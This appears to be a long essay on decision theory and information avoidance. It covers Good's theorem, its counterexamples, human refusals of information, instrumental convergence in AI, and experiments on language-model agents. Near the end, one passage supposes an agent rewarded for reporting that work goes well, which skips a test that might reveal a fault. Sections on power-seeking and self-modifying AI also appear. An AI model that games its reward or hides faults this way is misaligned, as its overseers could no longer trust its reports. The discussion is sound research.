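Suppose a man must decide whether to rely on a neighbor for help. If she helps, she gets 4 units from him, but helping costs her 1 unit nine times out of ten and 12 units otherwise. He gains 2 units if she helps and loses 30 if he relies on her and she doesn't. If she checks the cost first, she will help only when it is low. He would then lose 1.2 units on average by relying on her, so he won't, and she gets nothing. If he can see that she doesn't check, he knows she will help, because the average cost of 2.1 is less than the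 4 she receives. She then gains 1.9 units on average. Here too, she would do best to check in secret, which would give her an average of 2.7.

In these cases, others keep cooperating with the agent, or refrain from exploiting her, because they can see that she doesn't have the information. Bostrom's assumption that agents are not transparent to one another does not hold here.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971 how news can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they trade. Insurance is the simplest case. Suppose two merchants each own a ship worth 100, and a storm has sunk one of the ships, but neither knows which. They can agree that whoever still has a ship will pay the other 50. Suppose also that each merchant values wealth at its square root, so the first units matter most. With the agreement, each is sure of 50, which they value at about 7.1. Without it, each has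 an even chance of having 100, valued at 10, or nothing, valued at 0, for an average value of 5.

If a messenger announces which ship sank before the merchants sign their agreement to insure each other, the lucky merchant won't sign. Judged before the announcement, the news lowers the value of each merchant's position from 7.1 to 5 and improves no decision. The same news would do no harm a day later, after they had signed. Good's proof doesn't apply because the announcement removes the chance to insure. The merchants lose even if they have no feelings about the news. A machine would also lose if the first units of a resource did more for its goal than later ones.

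If one merchant heard the news alone and the other didn't suspect it, she could insure only when her own ship had sunk, and her average would rise to about 8.5. If the other merchant knew she had heard, he would refuse any deal she still wanted. George Akerlof showed in 1970 how the same suspicion can ruin a market for used cars, because buyers fear that any car an informed seller is willing to sell is a bad one.

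Osborne concludes that more information can hurt players in games but never someone deciding alone, because that person can always ignore it. Wheeler calls this the received view and thinks it is wrong.

### A clock without marks

The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow also reject this view. In their paper *Don't Look Now*, a lone agent with steady preferences loses money by glancing at a clock. The clock has one hand and no marks, and the hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. By glancing, the agent can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

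She can buy either of two bets for 60 cents. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, and the other if it is even. She can choose now or look at the clock first.

1. If she doesn't look, odd and even are equally likely. Each bet is worth 50 cents, so she buys neither and loses nothing.
2. If she looks and the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even. The bet on even now seems worth about 67 cents, so she buys it and loses 60 cents.
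3. If she looks and the hand is at an even number, two of the three remaining positions are odd. She buys the bet on odd and again loses 60 cents.

She can work all this out beforehand, so she should refuse to look, even though looking is free and she will reason correctly from what she sees.

On Ahmed and Salow's account, she can't avoid the loss by inferring that the hand is at the middle of the three positions, because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. For all she can tell, the glance might have left 51, 52 and 53 open, or 53, 54 and 55. If she knew that it had left exactly 52, 53 and 54, she could infer that the hand was at 53, which is more than anyone can learn from a glance at an unmarked clock.

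Good's proof fails here because it assumes that exactly one of the possible results will occur and that the agent learns which. With the clock, the possible results overlap. If the hand is at 52, "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" are both true, but she would learn only the first.

Ahmed and Salow argue that an agent can act on evidence without knowing what it is, which a critic might doubt. They use an old story about a dog that comes to a fork with three paths. The dog smells that its quarry took neither of the first two and runs down the third. It acts sensibly on its belief without knowing that it has one.

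A critic might also say that a person who glances at the clock would favor the middle position. If she gave it a probability of 0.8 and each neighbor 0.1, she would buy the winning bet, and looking would help. Ahmed and Salow accept this but point out that, if the bets are suitably priced, their problem returns whenever each neighbor gets more than 0.25. Such probabilities would suit someone who guesses the position correctly one time in three and is never off by more than one.

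The example depends heavily on the agent's limited access to its own state. An agent that found it was two-thirds confident of an even number could infer that the number was odd. In Ahmed and Salow's variant, the agent knows which bet it prefers but not how confident it is. It sees the hand a little longer when the number is odd, without noticing the extra time. It becomes certain of odd when the number is odd and two-thirds confident of odd when the number is even, so it always bets on odd and loses 10 cents on average. But a machine that recorded its sensor's exact output and reasoned from that record would have results that don't overlap, and Good's proof would apply to it.

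### Agents that don't maximize expected utility

Ahmed and Salow's second counterexample concerns an agent that learns exactly what an observation reveals but ranks gambles in a way Good ruled out. The example uses a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 lottery tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
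|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Option B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Option D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, because both will probably pay nothing and A has the larger prize. They also prefer D to C, because D guarantees a million. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't have both preferences. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D, so the two choices are equivalent. The rule that shared outcomes shouldn't affect a choice is the independence axiom.

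Suppose a person with these preferences can learn for free whether the ticket is above 11. If it is, she has nothing left to decide. If it isn't, A and C both become a ten-in-eleven chance of five million, and B and D both become a sure million. If she then prefers the gamble, she will choose C over D, although she wanted D before looking. If she then prefers the sure million, she will choose B over A, although she wanted A before looking. So in at least one of the two problems, she has a reason beforehand not to look.

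Many theorists think this counts against her preferences, not against looking. Someone could charge her a dollar to withhold the information, and she would pay for an option she could have had for nothing. Defenders of the preferences reply that she couldn't have had it for nothing, because she would have changed her mind after hearing the news. Ahmed and Salow don't settle the dispute, so their example shows that the theorem depends on a contested view of rationality, but not that a rational agent should ever refuse to look.

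Wheeler reaches a similar result for agents whose probabilities are vague. Suppose someone can say only that Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup is between 10 and 90 percent. She must take a bet or pay 50 cents to get out of it. The bet wins her a euro if Germany wins and a fair coin lands heads, or if Germany loses and the coin lands tails. Otherwise it costs her a euro. Before she sees the coin, her chance of winning the bet is exactly one half whatever Germany's chances are, so the bet is worth zero and she takes it. Once she has seen the coin, whether it landed heads or tails, her chance is between 10 and 90 percent. If she judges options by their worst case, she treats the bet as an average loss of 80 cents and pays the 50 cents instead. She can foresee this, so she would rather not see the coin.

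Galanis (2021) links these failures to inconsistency over time. An agent is consistent in this sense if, whenever two plans pay the same unless a certain event happens, the plan it would prefer after learning that the event happened is the one it already preferred. Within a broad class of preferences, a single agent always welcomes information if and only if it is consistent in this way. The woman at the party is also inconsistent, but because of impatience rather than an unusual attitude to risk.

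Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle, Conditionality, that holds in both of their counterexamples. Under this principle, a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent can do this without learning the answer, for example by programming a computer to place one bet if the answer is yes and another if it is no. This can't leave the agent worse off by its own present standards, because it could also program the computer to place the same bet either way. Their proof requires only that the agent can rank its options consistently.

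With the clock, the agent would let a machine read the hand exactly and place the winning bet, for a profit of 40 cents. If the agent looked for itself, its bet would also depend on where the hand points, but in the wrong way. The woman at the party has a similar problem. She would be happy for her smoking to depend on the true harm if she could write the rule tonight, but if she learns the answer, tomorrow's self will write it. The benefit of making an action depend on the facts doesn't carry over simply to dealings with others, though. The neighbor who can make her help depend on its cost loses the man's trust if he knows that she can.

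### Records that an agent should leave unread

An observation can also remove an option without anyone else responding to it. A laboratory test may use up the only sample, and opening a message may alert the sender through a read receipt. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether AI agents built on language models notice such effects and plan for them.

Zhang wrote 60 small stories in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once, usually to make a single change. Under the main rule, anything the agent has read stays true after it travels back. In one story, a dragon dance happens only if the troupe's van carries the golden dragon head and the troupe goes to the right gate. The head gets left behind seven times out of ten. The agent can go back and put the head on the van, and tell the troupe which gate to use.

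The agent needs to read the parade notice, which names the gate, but it should not look at a photo of the storage room taken an hour after the van left. If the photo shows the head still on its stand, the agent can no longer move it. The agent is certain to succeed if it reads only the notice, but its chance of success falls to 30 percent if it also looks at the photo.

In half of the stories, the best plan is to leave one such trap record unread. In the other half, the agent needs to read a particular record, sometimes even though reading it fixes a fact, so an agent can't do well just by reading less. Zhang ran five models through 20,520 episodes in November 2026 and compared their choices with the best possible ones, which a program had calculated. The table shows how often each model read the trap record, in percent.

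| Model | Reading is harmless | Reading fixes facts | Reading fixes facts, and notes name them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48 | 39 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 56 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 72 | 81 |

Without help, only DeepSeek Flash left nearly all the traps unread. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read them more often when reading was harmful than when it was harmless, and it succeeded in 67 percent of these episodes, compared with 91 percent for the best possible policy.

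Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule. After reading a trap record that fixed a fact they needed to change, Haiku and Luna almost never tried to change it. Sonnet tried in about two fifths of such cases, but almost always said the attempt would fail. Their mistake was deciding to read the record in the first place. In the replies Zhang examined, Haiku and Sonnet mostly treated the record as a way to find out which change was needed. In one story, Haiku calculated that traveling at once gave it a 60 percent chance of success. It also recognized that the photo might make success impossible, but it didn't compare the two plans. It read the photo, which cut its chance to 30 percent.

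Reminders helped these three models. A single sentence after the rule, saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible, prevented about a third of Luna's trap reads and half of Haiku's and Sonnet's. When Zhang put the same general reminder under every record, the rates of trap reads fell to 3 percent for Haiku, 6 percent for Luna and 1 percent for Sonnet. This worked about as well as notes naming the specific fact that reading each record would fix in place, so the models could work out the consequences once reminded. They also kept reading the records they needed. No reminder helped GPT-4o-mini, an older model.

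The exact rates depend on the wording. When Zhang rephrased the rule, Sonnet read the traps even more often and Luna less often. The stories are also short and artificial, and they state that reading has consequences, which real tasks rarely do. Zhang drafted them with a Claude model, and no human has independently checked them yet. Still, the models' errors are the reverse of the avoidance seen in people, because the models read records that their own goal called for leaving unread.

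### Whether these cases hide a cost

According to Wheeler, defenders of Good's theorem reply to cases like these that every apparent exception involves a hidden drawback to learning. Once the agent takes that drawback into account, it faces an ordinary choice between avoiding it and making better decisions.

The reply works well for the photo of the dragon head, which lowers the agent's chance of success by 70 points. It also works for the merchants, who lose their insurance, and for the neighbor, who loses the man's trust. In all three cases, looking changes something besides the agent's beliefs, so the information is not free in Good's sense.

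It works less well for the clock. Looking takes nothing from the agent and leaves both bets on offer at the same price. The agent loses because its new beliefs lead it to make a worse choice. The same is true of the woman at the party and of the person who sees the coin. One can say that the information isn't free because the worse choice brings an expected loss, but Good's theorem was supposed to show that free evidence never leads to such a loss. If "free" also excludes harm that comes through the agent's own later choices, the theorem can't be wrong, but an agent would have to work out whether to look before it could tell whether the information was free.

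These harms include lost money, broken agreements, failed plans and damaged health. Unlike the dread of a patient who refuses a diagnosis, they can matter to an agent whatever it feels about its beliefs. Knowledge can therefore be a poor means to an agent's goals even when no belief is pleasant or painful to it.

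## Does information avoidance refute the claim that capable agents seek knowledge?

Some college students in California gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had herpes, though the result could have helped them protect a partner. Refusals like theirs look like counterexamples to the prediction that capable agents seek knowledge. Written out in full, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

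1. If knowledge is a convergent instrumental goal, capable agents take free information that bears on their decisions.
2. People are capable agents.
3. People often decline free information that bears on their decisions.
4. Therefore, knowledge is not a convergent instrumental goal.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to keep the prediction has to find fault with one of them.

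Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh also argue from human behavior in *AI prediction case study 5*. They treat people as possible counterexamples to Omohundro's claim that AI systems of almost any design would try to improve themselves and acquire resources. If an AI could have any motivation a person can have, and almost any motivation leads to these drives, then people should have them too. But many people lack these drives. They seldom try to become more rational, and some think it would be wrong to. The Puritan minister John Cotton, for example, warned that learning makes people fitter to serve Satan.

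Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Omohundro gave strong evidence that such drives *could* arise in almost any AI. In their view, to show that the drives very likely *would* arise, he would have to explain either why superintelligent machines would differ from the many people who lack them, or why those people would develop them if they became superintelligent.

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) counts "the messy case of human motivations" among four challenges to Omohundro and Bostrom's theory. He finds these challenges far from conclusive, but thinks they call for caution about the theory's predictions. He also thinks no other framework is available for making such predictions.

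*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces some of the disorder in human motives to evolution. In arguments for convergent goals, the agent usually has one overriding goal that determines all its others. People instead have many separate motives, triggered by different situations. A fact can serve one motive and frustrate another, as when it helps a patient get good treatment but disturbs their peace of mind.

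### Three versions of the claim

Bostrom never claimed that every capable agent accepts all free and relevant information. One clear refusal would refute that claim, but it is weaker evidence against a more modest one.

A more moderate claim is that most capable agents seek knowledge in most situations, and people generally do. They avoid information on a few subjects, such as their health, their money and the harm they do to others, but look up prices and directions without hesitation. James Watson wanted to know every result from his genome except one. Eil and Rao's participants avoided bad news about their intelligence or looks, but not a low number that had nothing to do with them.

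One weakness of this reply is that the few subjects people avoid bear on some of their most important decisions, and on some of these subjects most people choose not to know. For example, most people at risk of Huntington disease never take the genetic test for it. A theory that predicted an agent's behavior everywhere except in such cases would miss a great deal.

Still, the claim is about possible agents with all sorts of goals, and people are a small and unusual part of that range. Because people share the feelings evolution gave them, billions of people may count as closer to one example than to billions of independent ones.

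In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives "most" a precise meaning. He imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility but has random final goals, so any outcome is as likely to be its favorite as any other. A goal is weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose it as not, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than not, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to choose it. Free information is always at least weakly convergent because, as in Good's theorem, looking at it only adds options.

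Suppose an agent is offered a free medical test and cares only about which of four outcomes occurs: being ill or well, with or without treatment. Without the test, it must choose treatment in both cases or in neither. With the test, it can also choose treatment only if ill, or only if well. For half of all possible rankings of the four outcomes, the same choice is best in both cases, so the test is useless. For the other half, the best choice depends on the result, so the test helps. It never does harm. If agents with no use for the test toss a coin to decide whether to take it, three quarters of all agents will take it.

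The agents in this example don't care about knowing as such. We can include that preference by splitting each of the four outcomes into two, one where the agent knows the result and one where it doesn't. Looking then no longer just adds options, and an agent that hates knowing may refuse a useful test, as people do. But among random goals, a strong distaste for knowing is no more common than a strong taste for it, and looking still allows more plans. Another of Tarsney's results shows that an agent with random goals remains at least as likely to look as not. So people who refuse tests show that such agents are possible, but not that they are typical.

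Real AI systems won't have random goals, because developers train them for particular tasks. Tarsney uses random goals to represent our ignorance of what an agent wants. He points out that most real choices involve tradeoffs, so his results about adding options will rarely apply exactly.

The weakest claim is that every agent has some reason to get information that bears on its decisions. The anxious patient in the first worked example had a reason to take the test and a stronger reason not to. Refusals like hers are consistent with this claim, but it also doesn't let us predict what any agent will do.

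Bostrom argues that because certain means are useful, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this inference needs more support. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that even if agents do pursue something, it's still an open question how far they will go to get it. A general reason to want information therefore doesn't establish how much comfort, money or trust an agent would give up for it.

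In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) draws the same distinction. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't trying to become one because he values his time more. He also imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If the machine stopped to improve its mind first, the milk would arrive later.

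Gallow, too, gives his imaginary machine random desires and asks which choices it is likely to make. He finds that it will tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more choices open. He finds no such tendency to improve its own mind, the heading under which Bostrom discusses knowledge. This doesn't contradict Tarsney's result, which concerns information an agent can get without giving anything up. Gallow asks whether the machine will pursue an improvement when what it must give up, the risks and the alternatives all count.

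### Whether the refused information was free

Premises 1 and 3 both contain the word "free", and the objection works only if the word means the same thing in both. Good's theorem supports premise 1 when information is free in every respect, so that knowing it does not in itself make the agent worse off. The evidence for premise 3 comes mostly from information that cost no money, but even a test with no fee has a downside for someone who dreads the result.

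If "free" means free of charge, Good's theorem does not support premise 1. If it means free in every respect, the refusals do not support premise 3 unless they had nothing to do with how it feels to know. The evidence does not support both premises under either reading, so refusing information out of dread does not refute the theorem.

A reader who commented on Armstrong and colleagues' article made a related point by comparing knowledge to money. People earn money to spend on things they want, so spending it on a trip to Tahiti doesn't show that they had no use for it. Likewise, someone who gives up useful knowledge for peace of mind has traded a means for something she wants for its own sake, as one would expect a sensible agent to do.

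On this defense, however, the theorem no longer shows that everyone should look, because once beliefs can hurt, the answer depends on how each agent feels about what it may find out. Convergent goals were appealing because they would let us predict an agent's behavior without knowing what it wants. Gallow points out that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small for a machine means assuming something about its desires. He argues that if intelligence can go with any desires, we should distrust such assumptions.

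Gallow also warns that claims about cost-free things can be true but empty. A cost-free ability is never bad to have, but the same is true of a cost-free birthday candle, and that is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to collect candles. Good's theorem is more informative because it implies a gain whenever the evidence could change the agent's choice for the better. This can happen with almost any goal, whereas few goals call for candles. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that real information will be cost-free in the required sense.

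### Explaining refusals without inventing feelings

A theory that explains refusals of information by how it feels to know can become impossible to disprove. Armstrong and colleagues note that any series of decisions maximizes some utility function, if the function is complicated enough. A theorist can add a term for dread when a man refuses a test and a term for curiosity when he takes the next one, so that the theory fits whatever he does.

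One safeguard is to measure the feeling in money and then use that figure to predict other choices. Suppose a woman would pay $10 to avoid a result, but not $20. She should then accept the result if someone pays her $20 to hear it, or if a new treatment makes knowing it worth $20 more to her. If she still refuses in both cases, a dislike of that size can't be the whole explanation. The herpes experiment, which used a single price, showed that some people would pay to avoid a result, but it did not show that the amount predicts their other choices.

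Another safeguard is to make predictions that could fail. Grossman and van der Weele's theory of self-image correctly predicted that fewer people would avoid learning the stranger's payoffs once the information could no longer oblige them to be generous. The optimal expectations model's prediction failed, because people with the most visible symptoms of Huntington disease were the most likely to deny any risk. The test of the model of investors' logins was easier, because Karlsson and colleagues inferred the model's key numbers from the behavior they wanted to explain.

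### Mistakes, weakness and ability

Some people may refuse information without preferring ignorance. Many of Exley and Kessler's participants seem to have lost money through carelessness, and some people who gave up money to avoid a herpes test later said they would like to know whether they had the virus. A defender of the claim that capable agents seek knowledge can say that these people made mistakes or lost their nerve, and that a more capable agent would not have.

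But the prediction is about what agents do, including their mistakes, so its defender has to add that such mistakes become rarer as agents become more capable. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give a reason to think so in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Whatever its goal, with few exceptions, a somewhat irrational AI would achieve that goal better by making itself rational, unless this made other agents treat it worse. People can't rewrite their own minds, so their persistent errors may be a poor guide to how a self-modifying machine would behave.

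Armstrong and colleagues see reasons why such a machine might not correct its own reasoning. It might avoid the change to protect values that it couldn't fully express as a utility function. If others seldom exploited its errors, it would also have little to gain by correcting them. Better reasoning removes only mistakes, and the anxious patient in the worked example had made none, so she would still refuse the test unless her feelings changed as well.

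Premise 2 also depends on what "capable" means. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, responds to Müller and Cannon, who think the usual argument about dangerous AI is flawed because "intelligence" is ambiguous. It can mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends, or general intelligence, which covers much more. Häggström thinks the argument survives. Bostrom's prediction about knowledge relies on instrumental intelligence. People can be intelligent in the general sense but uneven at choosing means, so although they are capable agents, they are perhaps not capable enough in the instrumental sense.

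Santhanagopalan, Risen and Kinzler (2025), in *Becoming an Ostrich*, found that information avoidance increased with age in three experiments with 320 American children aged 5 to 10. If avoidance were mostly a failure of reasoning, one would expect it to decline as children grow up. In one scenario, the researchers asked children whether they wanted to watch a video about why their favorite or least favorite candy was bad for their teeth. According to the University of Chicago's *Origins of the 'Ostrich Effect'*, children of 5 and 6 generally wanted to know, while older children didn't want to hear about their favorite candy but were happy to learn about their least favorite.

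The second experiment adapted the moral wiggle room game. Children chose between two buckets of stickers and could see which gave them more, but not how many their partner would get. They could find that out without giving anything up. Older children more often chose not to find out and took the bucket that gave them more.

Avoiding information takes some skill. A child has to foresee that an answer may spoil her pleasure or make her feel obliged to share, and realize she can prevent this by not asking. In the third experiment, even the younger children avoided information when the researchers encouraged them to protect their feelings. This suggests that young children can dislike bad news too, but don't yet think to avoid it on their own.

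Children change in many other ways between 5 and 10, and may come to care more about seeming fair, so the trend doesn't show that growing ability causes avoidance. A review, *Children and wilful ignorance* (2025), identifies two distinct ways the behavior develops, so one rising trend may combine different changes. As an exception to the pattern, children of all ages were willing to learn that they had done badly on a test. Santhanagopalan suspects that schools teach them they can improve with effort, which would make a bad result more useful to know about and seem less permanent.

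Among adults, the evidence is mixed. More educated people avoided medical information somewhat less in Offer and colleagues' analysis, perhaps because they have easier access to doctors, but the ostrich effect at Vanguard was stronger in older savers and those with larger balances. Whether people who are good with numbers avoid information less is unclear. Watson's example shows that ability doesn't prevent avoidance. Even a clear trend among people would be a weak guide to the machines Bostrom had in mind, because the differences between people are small compared with the difference between people and those machines.

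### What an artificial agent would need

An artificial agent would avoid information as a frightened patient does only if its objective depended partly on its own beliefs, it could foresee how news might change those beliefs, and it had some control over what it observed. Many AI agents already choose what to look up, and a capable one could foresee the effects of news, but such an objective would be unusual. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, the reward normally depends on the state of the world rather than on what the agent believes. A chess program, for example, would be rewarded for winning, however likely it had thought a win was.

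Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an objective that does depend on what the agent expects. Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, wants to explain how people choose their own goals and how a machine might do so too. He calls an objective "subjective" if it is defined by features of the agent itself. His main example starts from the prediction error, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

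$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t.$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\hat V_t$ is the agent's estimate of all the reward still to come. The number $\gamma$, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected. Gershman's agent tries to maximize the expected total of its future errors:

$$U = E\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t \delta_t\Big) = V - \hat V.$$

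Every estimate after the first appears in the sum twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves $V$, the true value of the agent's position, minus $\hat V$, the agent's present estimate of that value. Gershman's agent therefore pursues pleasant surprises. An agent that only maximized reward would keep returning to the end of a maze if it found a reward there each time, but Gershman's agent moves on to a goal it has not yet mastered once it knows the way.

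The same objective is supposed to explain both avoidance and curiosity. Suppose the agent's position is worth 50 but the agent estimates it at 80. Then $U$ is −30, because the agent is heading for disappointment. Gershman infers that the agent will tend to avoid information that might lower its estimate. If the agent had estimated 20, $U$ would be 30, and it should seek information because the surprise would be pleasant.

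Gershman argues that this fits the evidence. For avoidance, he cites Eil and Rao's experiment and the people at risk of Huntington disease who underestimate their risk and decline the test. For information seeking, he cites a 1974 experiment by Kendall. Like Stagner and Zentall's pigeons, Kendall's chose the option that gave them less food, but only if colored lights signaled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the delay between the light and the food makes pigeons underestimate what they will get, so the light comes as good news.

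For Huntington disease, surveys measured people's optimism separately from their decision about the test. Gershman has no comparable measure of pessimism in pigeons. His only support for it is indirect evidence that pigeons make this choice mainly when the delay is long. If a theorist can decide after the fact whether an animal was optimistic or pessimistic, the theory can fit either choice.

The equation also doesn't produce avoidance on its own. Gershman notes that if the estimate stays fixed, maximizing $U$ is the same as maximizing true value, since the agent subtracts the same number from every option. Such an agent would accept useful information as readily as any other agent. The model needs a further assumption to produce avoidance, and Gershman suggests that agents delay disappointments as long as possible because later ones count for less. If an event loses a tenth of its weight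 with each step, a disappointment of 30 counts for only about 10 when it is ten steps away.

Gershman's agent also differs from the people in the optimal expectations model, who gain comfort from believing they are well. A higher estimate makes $U$ smaller, so the agent has no reason to deceive itself into a rosy belief, although it may put off losing one it already has.

Developers don't have to build an agent this way. Gershman describes a more general objective, $V - (1-\alpha)\hat V$, in which $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the objective depends only on surprises, and at 1 the agent is an ordinary reward maximizer with no special reason to avoid bad news. He says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and the paper reports no tests of an agent that uses it. The paper shows how an objective might lead a machine to avoid information, but it doesn't show that developers will choose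 such an objective.

They might do so by accident, however. If a developer rewarded an agent for reporting that its work was going well, rather than for the work itself, the agent could score better by skipping a test that might reveal a fault. Language models might also learn avoidance from people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that their values come mostly from the human texts they learn from. Experiments could test whether they have learned avoidance this way.

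### Agents that keep searching

Language-model agents made the opposite error in an experiment by Zhang, Wan and colleagues. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026) tested seven agents on questions that required combining two facts. The agents had eight actions per question and could search a small collection of paragraphs, look up keywords or give an answer. In some runs the researchers made the search tool return paragraphs from unrelated questions. In others the tool recovered after one to three such failures, so giving up at the first bad result was not always right.

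The researchers also asked the agents whether each result was useful, using a copy of the conversation so that the question could not influence what the agent did next. The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7 percent of questions. Most of the time they kept searching until they ran out of actions.

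This often hurt the models' performance. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions, and chose to answer only one of them at that point. When the researchers forced it to answer then, it got 114 right.

Zhang and colleagues didn't initially tell the models that their actions were limited or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing might have been reasonable. When the instructions included both facts, the smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last action. With the limit doubled to 16 actions, they answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and got no more questions right. Even when told how many results they had judged useless, they didn't use that number to decide when to stop. A rule imposed from outside the model did work. After five useless results in a row, it blocked every action except answering, and Haiku's success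 rate across all conditions rose from 50 to 60 percent.

This is poor support for the prediction that capable agents seek information. Agents that want information for its uses should stop consulting a source they judge useless. These agents kept following a procedure, much as the models in the time-travel stories read records that could only hurt their chances. The results also don't rule out that the agents were averse to some information, because the questions gave them no reason to fear the answers.

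It is also unclear whether more capable models will have the same fault. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 of the seven models based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, but it still used up all its actions on 45 percent of the questions where the outside rule would have stopped it. Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, did little better than the small ones. With its reasoning mode on, it often stopped too early instead. It answered from memory on 97 percent of questions when the tool had failed permanently, but when the tool would have recovered after two failures, it also answered 47 percent of questions before seeing a real result. Most of the seven models were small, and the failures were artificial. Real tools often return text that is partly right or out of date, and agents may handle such text differently.

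Greater ability would also affect the two problems differently. Searching a source that yields no information wastes effort whatever the agent wants, so both developers and capable agents have a reason to correct it. An agent that scored better by keeping a flattering estimate would have no such reason to stop avoiding information. More skill might only make it better at anticipating unwelcome news and avoiding it, as the older children did when they declined to hear about their favorite candy.
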